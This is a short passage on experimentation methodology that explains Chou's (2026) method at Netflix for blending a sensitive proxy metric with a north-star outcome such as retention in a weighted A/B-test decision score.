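Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, offers a way to use such answers when they are too noisy to decide a test alone. Chou's method at Netflix combines the estimated effect on a sensitive but indirect metric, P, with the effect on the outcome the company cares about, Y:

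decision score = aP + (1 − a)Y

The weight *a* depends on how closely P has followed Y in past tests and how precisely the new test measures both. As the new test gets larger, *a* falls towards zero and the decision depends more on Y. Chou's example of Y is subscriber retention, which most changes to recommendations affect too little for an ordinary test to detect. If Y were surveyed satisfaction, a company could use engagement to screen small tests and rely mainly on the survey in large ones.
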